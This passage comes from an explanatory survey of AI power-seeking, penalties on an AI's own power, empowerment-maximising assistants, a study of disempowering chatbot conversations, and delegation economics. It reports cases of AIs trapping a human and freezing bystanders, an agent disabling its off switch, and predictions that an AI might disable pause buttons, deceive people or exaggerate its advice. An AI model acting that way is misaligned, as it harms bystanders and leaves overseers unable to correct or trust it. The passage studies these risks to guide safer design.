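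For far-sighted agents, the ban gives the AI a way to trap the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the AI can keep the human inside by standing at the entrance. The AI had its highest POWER when the human was in the corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to close it off. The human's POWER was much lower in those positions. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

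Trapping the human also has a drawback for the AI, which has to stay at the entrance. In a reply to a reader, Harris said that the AI in this case did better by preserving its own options than by constraining the human's, but that the ability to trap the human was still valuable to it. Counting only actual blockades could therefore understate the importance of that ability.

### What a POWER correlation leaves out

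A POWER correlation measures how far the two agents agree about which positions are good, but not how good those positions are. Harris and Suo's figures show why this matters by comparing two states in which the short-sighted human stands on the same cell. In one, the AI is beside the human in a corridor, and in the other the AI is at a junction.

| Human POWER | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
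|---|---|---|
| AI in the corridor | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| AI at the junction | 0.653 | 0.651 |

The ban lowers human POWER in both states. It also brings the correlation across the whole maze closer to zero, which means the human and the AI agree more about where to stand. But a correlation compares positions under one set of rules, so it cannot show whether changing the rules would help.

The negative figures also depend on what the goals are about. In these experiments, the human cares as much about the AI's position as about its own. If each agent cared only about its own position, and the two could still share cells, the human's POWER would depend only on the human's cell and the AI's only on the AI's cell. The correlation over all 81 pairs would then be exactly zero. This would be a small version of Turner's divided universe. In practice, an AI that reorganises files nobody opens has almost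 no effect on anyone, while one that reorganises a shared calendar affects everybody who uses it.

A positive correlation also doesn't rule out conflict. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing *Minecraft*, a computer game about mining and building. They may benefit from most of each other's progress, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't have it.

Another problem is that the threshold of 0.2 depends on how the experimenters mixed the goals. Two highly correlated goals can still differ about which outcome is best. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, worth 1 to 100 to a person, and an AI values them in the same way except that it gives the person's worst outcome a value of 101. The goal correlation is 0.94, yet an AI free to choose picks the outcome worth 1 to the person. With the coin-toss method and the same correlation, the AI would pick the person's favourite 94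 per cent of the time and otherwise an outcome worth 50.5 on average, so the person could expect about 97. Harris and Suo acknowledge this weakness and consider a correlation coefficient unsuitable for measuring alignment in real applications.

The paper presents its results only as examples that prove certain effects can happen, selected from hundreds of experiments that covered a tiny part of the possible settings. It suggests trying rewards that are rare or very unequal, as they often are in life. The AI's behaviour during the human's training also matters. In early tests, a human trained beside an AI with a fixed routine was easier to exploit later than one trained beside an AI moving at random.

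The human's inability to adapt probably matters most. A person who had been trapped in a corridor once would be slower to enter it again. The human's frozen policy represents an extreme case in which AI systems change too quickly for people to respond, so the figures may be too pessimistic for cases where AI systems change more slowly.

### The break-even for one option

The same model can answer a more practical question, namely how likely an AI must be to share a person's goal before a particular option does more good than harm. For any given pair of goals, both agents behave in the same way whatever β is, because β affects only how often each kind of pair occurs. Human POWER is therefore a weighted average of its values at the two extremes:

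human POWER at β = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1 − β) × (POWER with unrelated goals)

This holds both with and without the option. Let L be the human POWER lost by giving the AI the option when the goals are unrelated, and let G be the human POWER gained when they are identical. Then

change in human POWER from giving the AI the option = βG − (1 − β)L

This is zero when

β = L / (L + G)

Taking the option away raises human POWER if β is below this break-even and lowers it if β is above.

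The same formula applies to giving the AI a better position. In the maze with shared cells, when the goals are unrelated, the human loses 0.680 − 0.653 = 0.027 if the AI moves from the corridor to the junction. If an AI with the human's goal could add the same amount from the junction, the break-even would be 0.5. To lower the break-even to 0.2, it would have to add four times as much, or 0.108.

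Three options that a household might give an AI show how much the answer can vary. The figures are invented.

| Option | L | G | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the family calendar | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Book the shared car | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| Change the locks | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

If β is 0.5, the household should let the AI read the calendar and book the car but not change the locks. With a single threshold for the whole house, at least one of these decisions would be wrong. The figures also change when options interact. An AI that can book the car, for example, may do more harm if it can also read the calendar and see when everyone needs the car.

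If the human's behavior stays the same, G cannot be negative, because an AI with the human's goal can ignore an option that wouldn't help. When L is negative, the option helps at every value of β. This happens in the maze when the agents can't share a cell. The human then has 0.011 more POWER with the AI at the junction than with the AI in the corridor beside the junction.

The formula is no longer exact if the human can adapt to β. At either extreme, the human can choose a policy suited to one kind of AI. In between, the same policy has to work for both kinds, so human POWER can fall below the weighted average. The effect of an option might then change sign more than once as β rises, in which case there would be no single break-even point.

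### Varying what the AI can do

Harris released POWERplay, the code for the experiments, in October 2022. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, still cites it as the tool that made power-seeking measurable in settings with several agents. Later work has come closer to testing restrictions directly.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests AI assistants with different abilities on a five-by-five board, which each assistant shares with the user it helps and a bystander. Boxes obstruct the two people as they walk to their goals. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's current goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps beside a trained assistant and beside one acting at random. The table gives the percentage of layouts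 in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities did not consistently increase harm. The option to freeze the bystander appeared disastrous with the assistant that infers goals but harmless with the one that assumes the bystander moves at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The second already allows for those movements in its calculations, so it has less reason to stop them.

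Removing an ability can contribute to harm. In one layout, the assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

Each row of percentages uses its own 100 random layouts, so differences between rows are less reliable than differences within a row. The percentages measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much. The random assistant is also an odd baseline, because it may help people by accident. In one layout, the bystander starts boxed into a corner and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as a loss because a random assistant might have moved the box, even though nobody took anything from the bystander.

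### Penalising changes in the AI's own power

Estimating L and G for the break-even formula requires knowing how an option affects people. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) avoids this requirement by measuring only the AI's abilities. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019).

The designer gives the AI a task and a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals, which can be random. The AI then loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the AI could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. The formula has three parts:

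penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing) |

scale(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, nothing)

AUP reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Dividing by the scale prevents the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result. The designer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the AI more cautious.

Suppose the purchasing agent from the hospital example can buy 7 tonnes of the chemical, 9 tonnes, or nothing. The auxiliary goals are to resell the chemical at a profit, keep cash in reserve, and make a different product. All the values are invented.

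| | Buy nothing | Buy 7 tonnes | Buy 9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to resell at a profit | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Ability to keep cash | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Ability to make another product | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Penalty ÷ scale | 0 | 3/30 = 0.10 | 16/30 = 0.53 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| AUP reward, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| AUP reward, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

When λ is 0.2, the agent buys 9 tonnes and leaves the hospitals short. When λ is between about 0.46 and 7, it buys 7 tonnes, which leaves them enough. The calculation doesn't refer to hospitals, but the penalty protects them because buying nearly the whole stock also changes what the agent itself could do. If λ is above 7, the agent buys nothing and is useless to the manufacturer.

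The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an AI that expected people to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, because staying on leaves it better able to achieve almost any goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports a test of this in one of five small gridworlds. The version that penalised only losses disabled its off switch, while the full method, looking several steps ahead, left the switch alone. In the other four worlds, the full method also avoided pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet from reaching somebody.

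Looking more than one step ahead was essential. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the AI stays on, and γ is 0.996, so that staying on forever is worth 250. The AI has two chances to disable its off switch. Its ability is 250 if it disables the switch at the first chance, and still 249 if it waits one step, because it could use the second chance. A comparison one step ahead therefore gives a penalty of only 1. A comparison that assumes the AI keeps doing nothing shows a difference of 250, because the AI would then be switched off.

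The auxiliary goals did not have to resemble what people wanted. The standard set-up used 30 random goals, but five were enough, which suggests that abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of larger worlds in which disturbances spread over time. It used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. An agent trained only on its task destroyed fragile green patterns in its way. The AUP agent did less of this damage, although its designers had not told it that the patterns mattered.

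### When the AI's power is a good stand-in for people's

The original argument for AUP is that designers often specify the wrong goal and correct it later. If a factory robot has already smashed the equipment, the correction comes too late. A robot that remains able to pursue many goals will probably remain able to pursue the corrected one. Its abilities matter to people because people will be able to redirect it, so the argument is much weaker if they can't.

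*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method protects only the futures open to the agent itself. Whether this also protects other people depends on how their abilities change as the AI's change. Four actions the purchasing agent might take illustrate the possibilities.

| Action | AI's abilities | People's abilities | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nearly all the chemical | Change a lot, mostly upwards | Fall | Prevents harm |
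| Breaks a machine that everybody uses | Fall | Fall | Prevents harm |
| Pays for a plant that doubles the supply | Rise | Rise | Discourages help |
| Cancels a hospital's delivery of something it never uses | Hardly change | Fall | Misses the harm |

AUP protects people well when actions that harm them also change what the AI can do, and when people seldom benefit from large changes in the AI's abilities. Competition for a scarce resource often meets both conditions. AUP works badly for an AI meant to build something new, because success would give more options to the AI as well as to everyone else.

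AUP applies the same penalty rate to every option, regardless of L and G in the break-even formula. If reading the calendar and changing the locks altered the household AI's abilities by the same amount, both would get the same penalty, although one has a break-even of 0.1 and the other of 0.9. AUP cannot distinguish them because it measures changes in the AI's abilities, while L and G measure effects on people. An extreme version of this problem occurred in the gridworlds, where finishing the task ended the episode and so removed all the agent's other abilities. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1 the agent never finished.

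Yang and colleagues object that a measure of which futures are reachable shows no loss when other agents take over the choice between them, as when the heiress's staff choose her dinner.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of AUP but measure scores from a group of overseers instead of the AI's own abilities, and adjust the strength of the penalty after each observed failure. An overseer could in principle score how much an action would leave other people able to do. A more direct approach is to make human power the AI's objective, as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) does in a gridworld.

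## AI systems that work to widen people's choices

An AI that shares a person's goal exactly gains and loses POWER when that person does, but designers rarely know the goal. Some researchers have therefore trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, so that the person's actions have more effect on what happens, whatever their goal is.

### Helping without knowing the goal

The assistant's reward is the user's empowerment, added up over time. Yang and colleagues, for example, use the following objective, where I stands for mutual information and H is the number of steps ahead:

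user's empowerment at s = I( user's next H actions ; state H steps later )

assistant's score = expected sum over t of ( γ^t × user's empowerment at step t )

Neither line includes the user's goal. Suppose a person stands in a cell with walls to the north and south and boxes in the cells to the west and east. The person can stay put or move one cell at a time but can't move the boxes. The western cell is a dead end, and the eastern cell leads to three more. The assistant can remove one box.

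| Box removed | Possible positions after one step | Possible positions after two steps | Empowerment over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| West | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| East | 2 | 5 | 2.32 bits |

The assistant has no reason to prefer either box when it looks one step ahead, but when it looks two steps ahead, it removes the eastern one. If the person is equally likely to want any of the five cells outside, this helps in four cases out of five. It does not help someone whose medicine is in the western cell, and an assistant that had asked that person would have removed the other box.

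The figures in the table assume that the person chooses actions in whatever way maximizes the mutual information. Much of the work on assistants instead uses effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. By that definition, someone who always walks east has zero bits of empowerment even after every box has gone, because the action never varies. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating empowerment as if the simulated people moved at random. But their estimate measures only the influence of the first of three moves, so it understates the control of a person who can carry out a plan.

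Mutual information is also hard to compute in a large world, so earlier methods used easier substitutes. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Du and colleagues used the variance of the end points a person would reach by moving at random in *AvE* (2020). This variance can be higher for a person who has fewer options. Someone equally likely to end up in either of two cells ten steps apart has a higher variance than someone equally likely to end up in any of ten adjacent cells. If both can choose where they go, the first person has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 3.32.

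Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) built an assistant that increases the number of choices available to another agent. According to Yang and colleagues, this measure of choice is simpler to calculate because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions. However, it may count a place as a choice even if the agent gets there only when someone else decides to take it there.

Myers and colleagues (2024) included actions again, approximating empowerment through contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to distinguish matching pairs of data from mismatched ones. If the network can easily match future states to actions, the actions have a lot of influence. The method scales better than direct calculation, but *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) points out that experiments until then had mostly used gridworlds or environments like video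 games.

### An assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A coding assistant suggests the next stretch of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. Long suggestions often begin well and then settle a question that the programmer wanted to decide. The researchers' method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop before that point:

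1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random place.
2. Have a language model that hasn't seen the programming problem estimate how likely each following token was. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, token by token, for as long as the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch of text and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. Their running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

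Typing predictable text gives a person little empowerment, or influence over the program, because a token cannot carry more information about the rest of the program than its own unpredictability allows. But unpredictable text can also be unimportant. A variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, and Empower still leaves it to the programmer.

In simulations on 554 competition problems, a language model played the programmer. With one of the three assistant models, training with Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt compared with the best alternative. But the model playing the programmer had also written the solutions the researchers trained the assistant on, so it was probably easier to predict than a person. Empower also did better when a different model played the programmer.

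Eighteen people then tried the method. Each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
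| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would rather use Empower. Judging by the table, they accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, against about 21 from the untrained model, so they preferred an assistant that contributed less. The version they used was bolder than the one in the simulations, with a threshold of about 0.06 instead of 0.8, because people in a pilot study had favoured that setting. None of these measures shows whether participants solved more problems or had more control over the result.

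### A measure of power for many people

An AI that affects many people needs some way to weigh one person's power against another's. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a measure for this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* in 2025. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, then derived a revised version from explicit axioms. It begins with C(g), the probability that a person who had goal g would reach it, discounted for delay. The next two steps combine goals and then people:

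one person's power = log₂ ( sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ )

everyone's power = −log₂ ( sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power) )

The number ζ sets how much reliability matters, and the suggested value is 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, has log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Standard empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, although the second person can't guarantee any particular outcome. C(g) also depends on a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of each other.

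The number ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the people with the least power. Suppose an AI could take away one person's only choice and greatly increase the power of two others.

| Power of three people, in bits | Average | Everyone's power, ξ = 1 | Everyone's power, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 2 | −0.32 | −0.04 |

The 2025 paper uses a ξ of 1 so that no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for the loss of someone's last bit. The table shows that gains to two others can. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, gains to k people who have 1 bit each can never make up for such a loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Keeping one person's last bit from being outweighed by gains to a million others therefore takes a ξ of about 20. With a value that high, the result depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power,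 and the AI would pass up large benefits to everyone else for a slight gain to that person.

A final step combines power over time and across uncertain outcomes, with further parameters that penalise uneven and risky paths. The axioms narrow down the formulas, but somebody still has to choose the parameters, and those choices are value judgements. The AI also maximises only softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best one, because the measure surely omits something that matters. Hard optimisation tends to degrade whatever a goal omits, as in the city that neglected its parks.

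### What such an AI would do

This measure is highest when people have about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β describes how reliably a person picks the option they want. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19, so offering people as many options as possible wouldn't maximise the measure.

| Options offered | Chance of picking the one wanted | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
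| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

A restriction that cut the menu from 100 options to 19 would therefore increase the person's power. Standard empowerment would fall from 6.64 bits to 4.25, because it assumes that people don't make mistakes.

The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before acting. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay lowers C(g) by 1 per cent. In the model, the person's C(g) is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers C(g) slightly, because the delay and the extra chance of error outweigh the benefit of catching more mistakes.

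The AI would also restrict itself. People plan better when they know how a machine will respond, so an AI that could make binding promises would have reason to make them. For example, it might label its buttons and commit to doing what each label says when somebody presses it. This would leave the AI with fewer options and give the people around it more power.

Some other predictions are less reassuring. The AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, since the people who rely on it would lose its help for good. It might also disable a pause button if it judged its help valuable enough. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this led them to coordinate better, or do research that only it could fully understand, and so gain more power than it gave to anyone. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to count such behaviour as undesirable, because it occurs only when it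 raises human power. But the AI judges this using a particular measure of power and its own model of the world. If either is flawed, the behaviour may not raise human power.

There is little experimental evidence so far. In the 2025 paper, the AI shared a small gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person, the experiment could not test how the AI would divide power between people. Most of the other predictions come from small models worked out on paper or from informal argument.

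Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach. An AI that overestimated what people can do could wrongly conclude that they don't need help. The designers also have to decide which goals to include and who counts as human. The paper doesn't study how people affect one another's power, and it doesn't yet offer a method for large worlds. The basic measure also doesn't discourage dependence on the AI. One suggested remedy is to make the AI assume that it might at any time start acting at random, or even against people, which would give it a reason to leave them able to cope without it.

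### When help for one person costs another

Most assistants work for a particular person and have no reason to consider anyone else's power. In the 400 layouts that Yang and colleagues generated, the assistant likewise has no reason to consider the bystanders' power.

Their theorem gives a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. An action is a trade-off if, compared with what a reference assistant would do, it increases the user's long-run empowerment and reduces the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes four more trade-off actions than the reference assistant over an episode, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, for a total loss of at least 1.2 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently gains the bystander at most 0.8 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.4 bits worse off.

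The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions, since the theorem doesn't predict how often an assistant will take such actions. It shows that an opportunity to harm the bystander isn't enough. The assistant has to use it repeatedly, and whether it does depends on its objective.

One form of trade-off is blocking a bottleneck. In one layout, an assistant that could push and pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. It did not know where the bystander wanted to go, and it stayed there until the user came that way. The behaviour varied a lot between training runs.

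The harm doesn't come from misunderstanding the user either. Yang and colleagues call their second objective "goal inference", but the assistant trained on it receives the user's actual goal. Yet this is the assistant that did so much harm when it had the option to freeze the bystander. An AI can therefore agree perfectly with the person it works for and still do great harm to someone else.

### Removing an ability or changing the objective

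Taking away the most capable assistant's abilities one at a time shows the effect of three restrictions. The figures are the percentages of layouts, before and after each restriction, in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| Restriction | Assistant maximises user's empowerment | Assistant pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| It can no longer freeze the bystander | 27% → 31% | 96% → 58% |
| It has a body and can move only adjacent boxes | 31% → 56% | 58% → 61% |
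| It can push boxes but no longer pull them | 56% → 43% | 61% → 49% |

Only two of these changes are large enough to be clear with 100 layouts per condition. Removing the power to freeze sharply reduces harm from the assistant that pursues the user's goal, and confining the other assistant to a body increases harm.

The second result makes sense if, as Yang and colleagues suggest, an assistant able to move any box has more ways to empower the user and so less need for those that harm the bystander. The assistant's body can also get in the way. In terms of the theorem, a restriction helps the bystander when it removes trade-offs the assistant was making, and hurts them when it removes the harmless alternatives.

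The table also suggests how to choose a restriction when the assistant's objective is uncertain. Removing the freezing ability is a good choice because it prevents a lot of harm in one case and makes no clear difference in the other. Confining the assistant to a body is a bad choice because it does harm in one case and has no clear benefit in the other. These judgements don't account for the user, who may also lose help under either restriction.

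The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in a separate set of 110 layouts where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

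Perhaps nobody wants equal weights. A user who paid for the assistant might object to them, while a hospital might want its patients to count for more than the nurse whose robot is in the corridor. A plain sum also gives no extra weight to people who have little power to begin with. If the user goes from 2 bits to 3 while the bystander goes from 1 to 0, the sum doesn't change. On Heitzig and Potham's measure with ξ = 1, their combined power falls from 0.42 to −0.17, so the AI would have a reason not to make this change. That protection weakens as the number of users grows, unless ξ grows too. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic in a crowd.

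### Options, outcomes and control

More options and better outcomes don't always give people more control. Suppose three AI assistants each help someone apply for a job. The first writes twenty letters, and the applicant can't tell which is best. The second writes one excellent letter and sends it. The third explains what employers look for, and the applicant writes a decent letter. The second may well get the best result this time, but the applicant learns nothing and has no say in what the letter claims. The third leaves the applicant better able to write the next letter alone.

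*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes one for the third kind of help. A simulated user, usually a student, asks for guidance on a question but doesn't want to be told the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives useful background and support without revealing the answer. *HumanAgencyBench* connects this kind of learning to both empowerment and POWER, since a person who has learned something can do more.

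An assistant can also weaken someone's control without removing any options, by changing what they believe or by making judgements for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less true to their values. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

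A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for such harm. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

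Severe cases were rare in the sample, which covered a week in December 2025. The most common was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks of distorted value judgements and of distorted actions each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

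In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the assistant agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it invented facts, which was rare. The user then built on its agreement. In the conversations about actions, it commonly wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged. Some users regretted a message as soon as they had sent it, and felt that it hadn't come from them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

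The study offers only limited evidence that assistants weaken people's judgement over time, because it examined conversations one by one and didn't compare users with similar people who had no assistant. Users who already doubted their own judgement may have been more likely to ask for verdicts and scripts. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study could not determine whether this was due to a change in the assistant, in the users or in which conversations users chose to give feedback on.

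Unlike human POWER, the definition doesn't count the loss of a skill as disempowering if the person can still see their situation clearly and act on their values. The example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation. Under human POWER, that person loses nothing while the satellites work but a good deal if they fail, so whether they count as disempowered depends on which case is the baseline.

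Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. An assistant trained to win approval could therefore learn to take over decisions that people would do better to make themselves. The finding also weakens the case for treating the 18 programmers' preferences as evidence of control, although coding was one of the areas with the least risk.

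Restricting assistants to technical subjects wouldn't necessarily leave people freer. The study flagged fewer than one in twelve conversations about relationships, and a ban on the subject would end the rest too. A narrower rule could stop the assistant from confirming claims it can't check, such as what an absent partner feels. Users would lose only the false certainty and could still ask for help with what to say.

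## How much discretion to give a partly aligned AI

People often rely on someone who knows more than they do and wants something slightly different. A builder, for example, knows which repairs a house needs but would like to sell a few more. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much freedom to give such an expert, and their models also apply to an AI whose goal mostly matches its user's.

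*The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) traces the subject to the economist Bengt Holmström, who asked how much discretion to give an expert who is better informed but possibly biased. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) describe the standard model in *Optimal delegation*. The person in charge cannot use payments to correct the expert's bias, and instead restricts the expert by committing in advance to a set of permitted decisions, from which the expert picks one.

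In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone who approves every recommendation because they cannot check any has only formal authority. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, which can gain real authority by choosing the options a manager considers and describing the trade-offs, even if the manager approves each decision.

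### The best cap

Suppose a homeowner uses an AI agent to order repairs after storms. The right amount to spend, θ (in thousands of pounds), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent can assess the damage. The agent comes from a repair firm and prefers to spend b more than the right amount. The homeowner's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

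If the homeowner bans the AI, the best they can do is spend 0.5 every time. The average loss is then 1/12, or 0.0833. If the AI has full discretion, it spends θ + b, and the loss is always b². With a cap of c, the AI spends θ + b when it can and c otherwise. For caps between b and 1 + b, the average loss is

loss(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term comes from repairs the cap does not affect, and the other two from repairs where the AI would otherwise exceed it. The loss changes with c at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. At this cap, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³ for b up to 0.5.

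When b is 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. Under that cap, the AI spends exactly 0.9 whenever the right amount is between 0.8 and 1. The right amount in those cases also averages 0.9, so the homeowner could not choose a better single figure for them.

| b | Ban | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.7 | 0.0540 |
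| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.5 | 0.0833 |

Full discretion is better than a ban as long as b is below about 0.29. The best spending cap is better than both until b reaches 0.5. At that point the AI always wants to spend at least 0.5, so it always spends the maximum allowed, and the homeowner could do just as well without the AI.

Tightening the cap helps at first and then does harm, and the turning point depends on b.

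| Cap | Loss when b = 0.1 | Loss when b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 1.0 | 0.0093 | 0.0720 |
| 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0633 |
| 0.8 | 0.0100 | 0.0567 |
| 0.7 | 0.0153 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0460 | 0.0687 |
| 0.3 | 0.1167 | 0.1233 |

Lowering the cap from 0.9 to 0.7 makes the homeowner worse off with the less biased AI and better off with the more biased one. For any b up to 1/3, a cap of 1 − 2b leaves the homeowner exactly as badly off as no cap, so someone who overestimates the bias by a factor of two loses the whole benefit of the cap. A very tight cap is worse than a ban, because the homeowner gets repairs worth only 0.3 but would have spent 0.5 without the AI.

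A partial limit was also best in the city that neglected its parks, but the AI's goal in that example left something out, whereas this AI pursues the right thing and aims for slightly too much of it.

### Asking for advice instead

The homeowner could keep the decision and ask the AI how much to spend. But the AI then has a reason to exaggerate, and the homeowner has a reason to discount what it says. When b is 0.1 and the homeowner cannot check the damage, the AI can credibly convey only whether the right amount is above or below 0.3. The homeowner then spends 0.65 if the answer is "above" and 0.15 if it is "below". If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the AI would like to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those two amounts, so it is indifferent between the two answers.

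The average loss from this arrangement is 0.0308, about three times the loss from full discretion. Once b reaches 0.25, the AI's advice carries no information. Wouter Dessein compared delegation with advice in 2002 and found that delegation is better when the two parties' preferences are close enough, which in the homeowner's case means b below about 0.29.

A person who cannot verify what an AI tells them can be worse off keeping the final say than giving it up. This result assumes that the AI reports strategically. An AI trained to report honestly would avoid the problem even if it preferred to spend more. A veto over each action is a different arrangement, because the AI must first propose something specific.

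### Menus and budgets

Caps are common. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) lists spending limits, price caps, deficit ceilings and tariff limits. Theory gives caps some support. Alonso and Matouschek show that a single permitted range is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned. In the earlier *Relational delegation* (2007), they find that for small biases a cap is best for any smooth distribution of circumstances.

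With a larger bias or an uneven distribution, it can be better to remove options from the middle. One of Jia's examples applies to the homeowner's case. Suppose b is 0.1 and the right amount is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances. If the homeowner permits only those two amounts, the AI always picks the right one. It would prefer to spend 0.5 on the smaller repair, but it picks 0.4 because that is much closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. The best cap, 0.9, lets the AI spend 0.5 on the smaller repair and has an average loss of 0.005.

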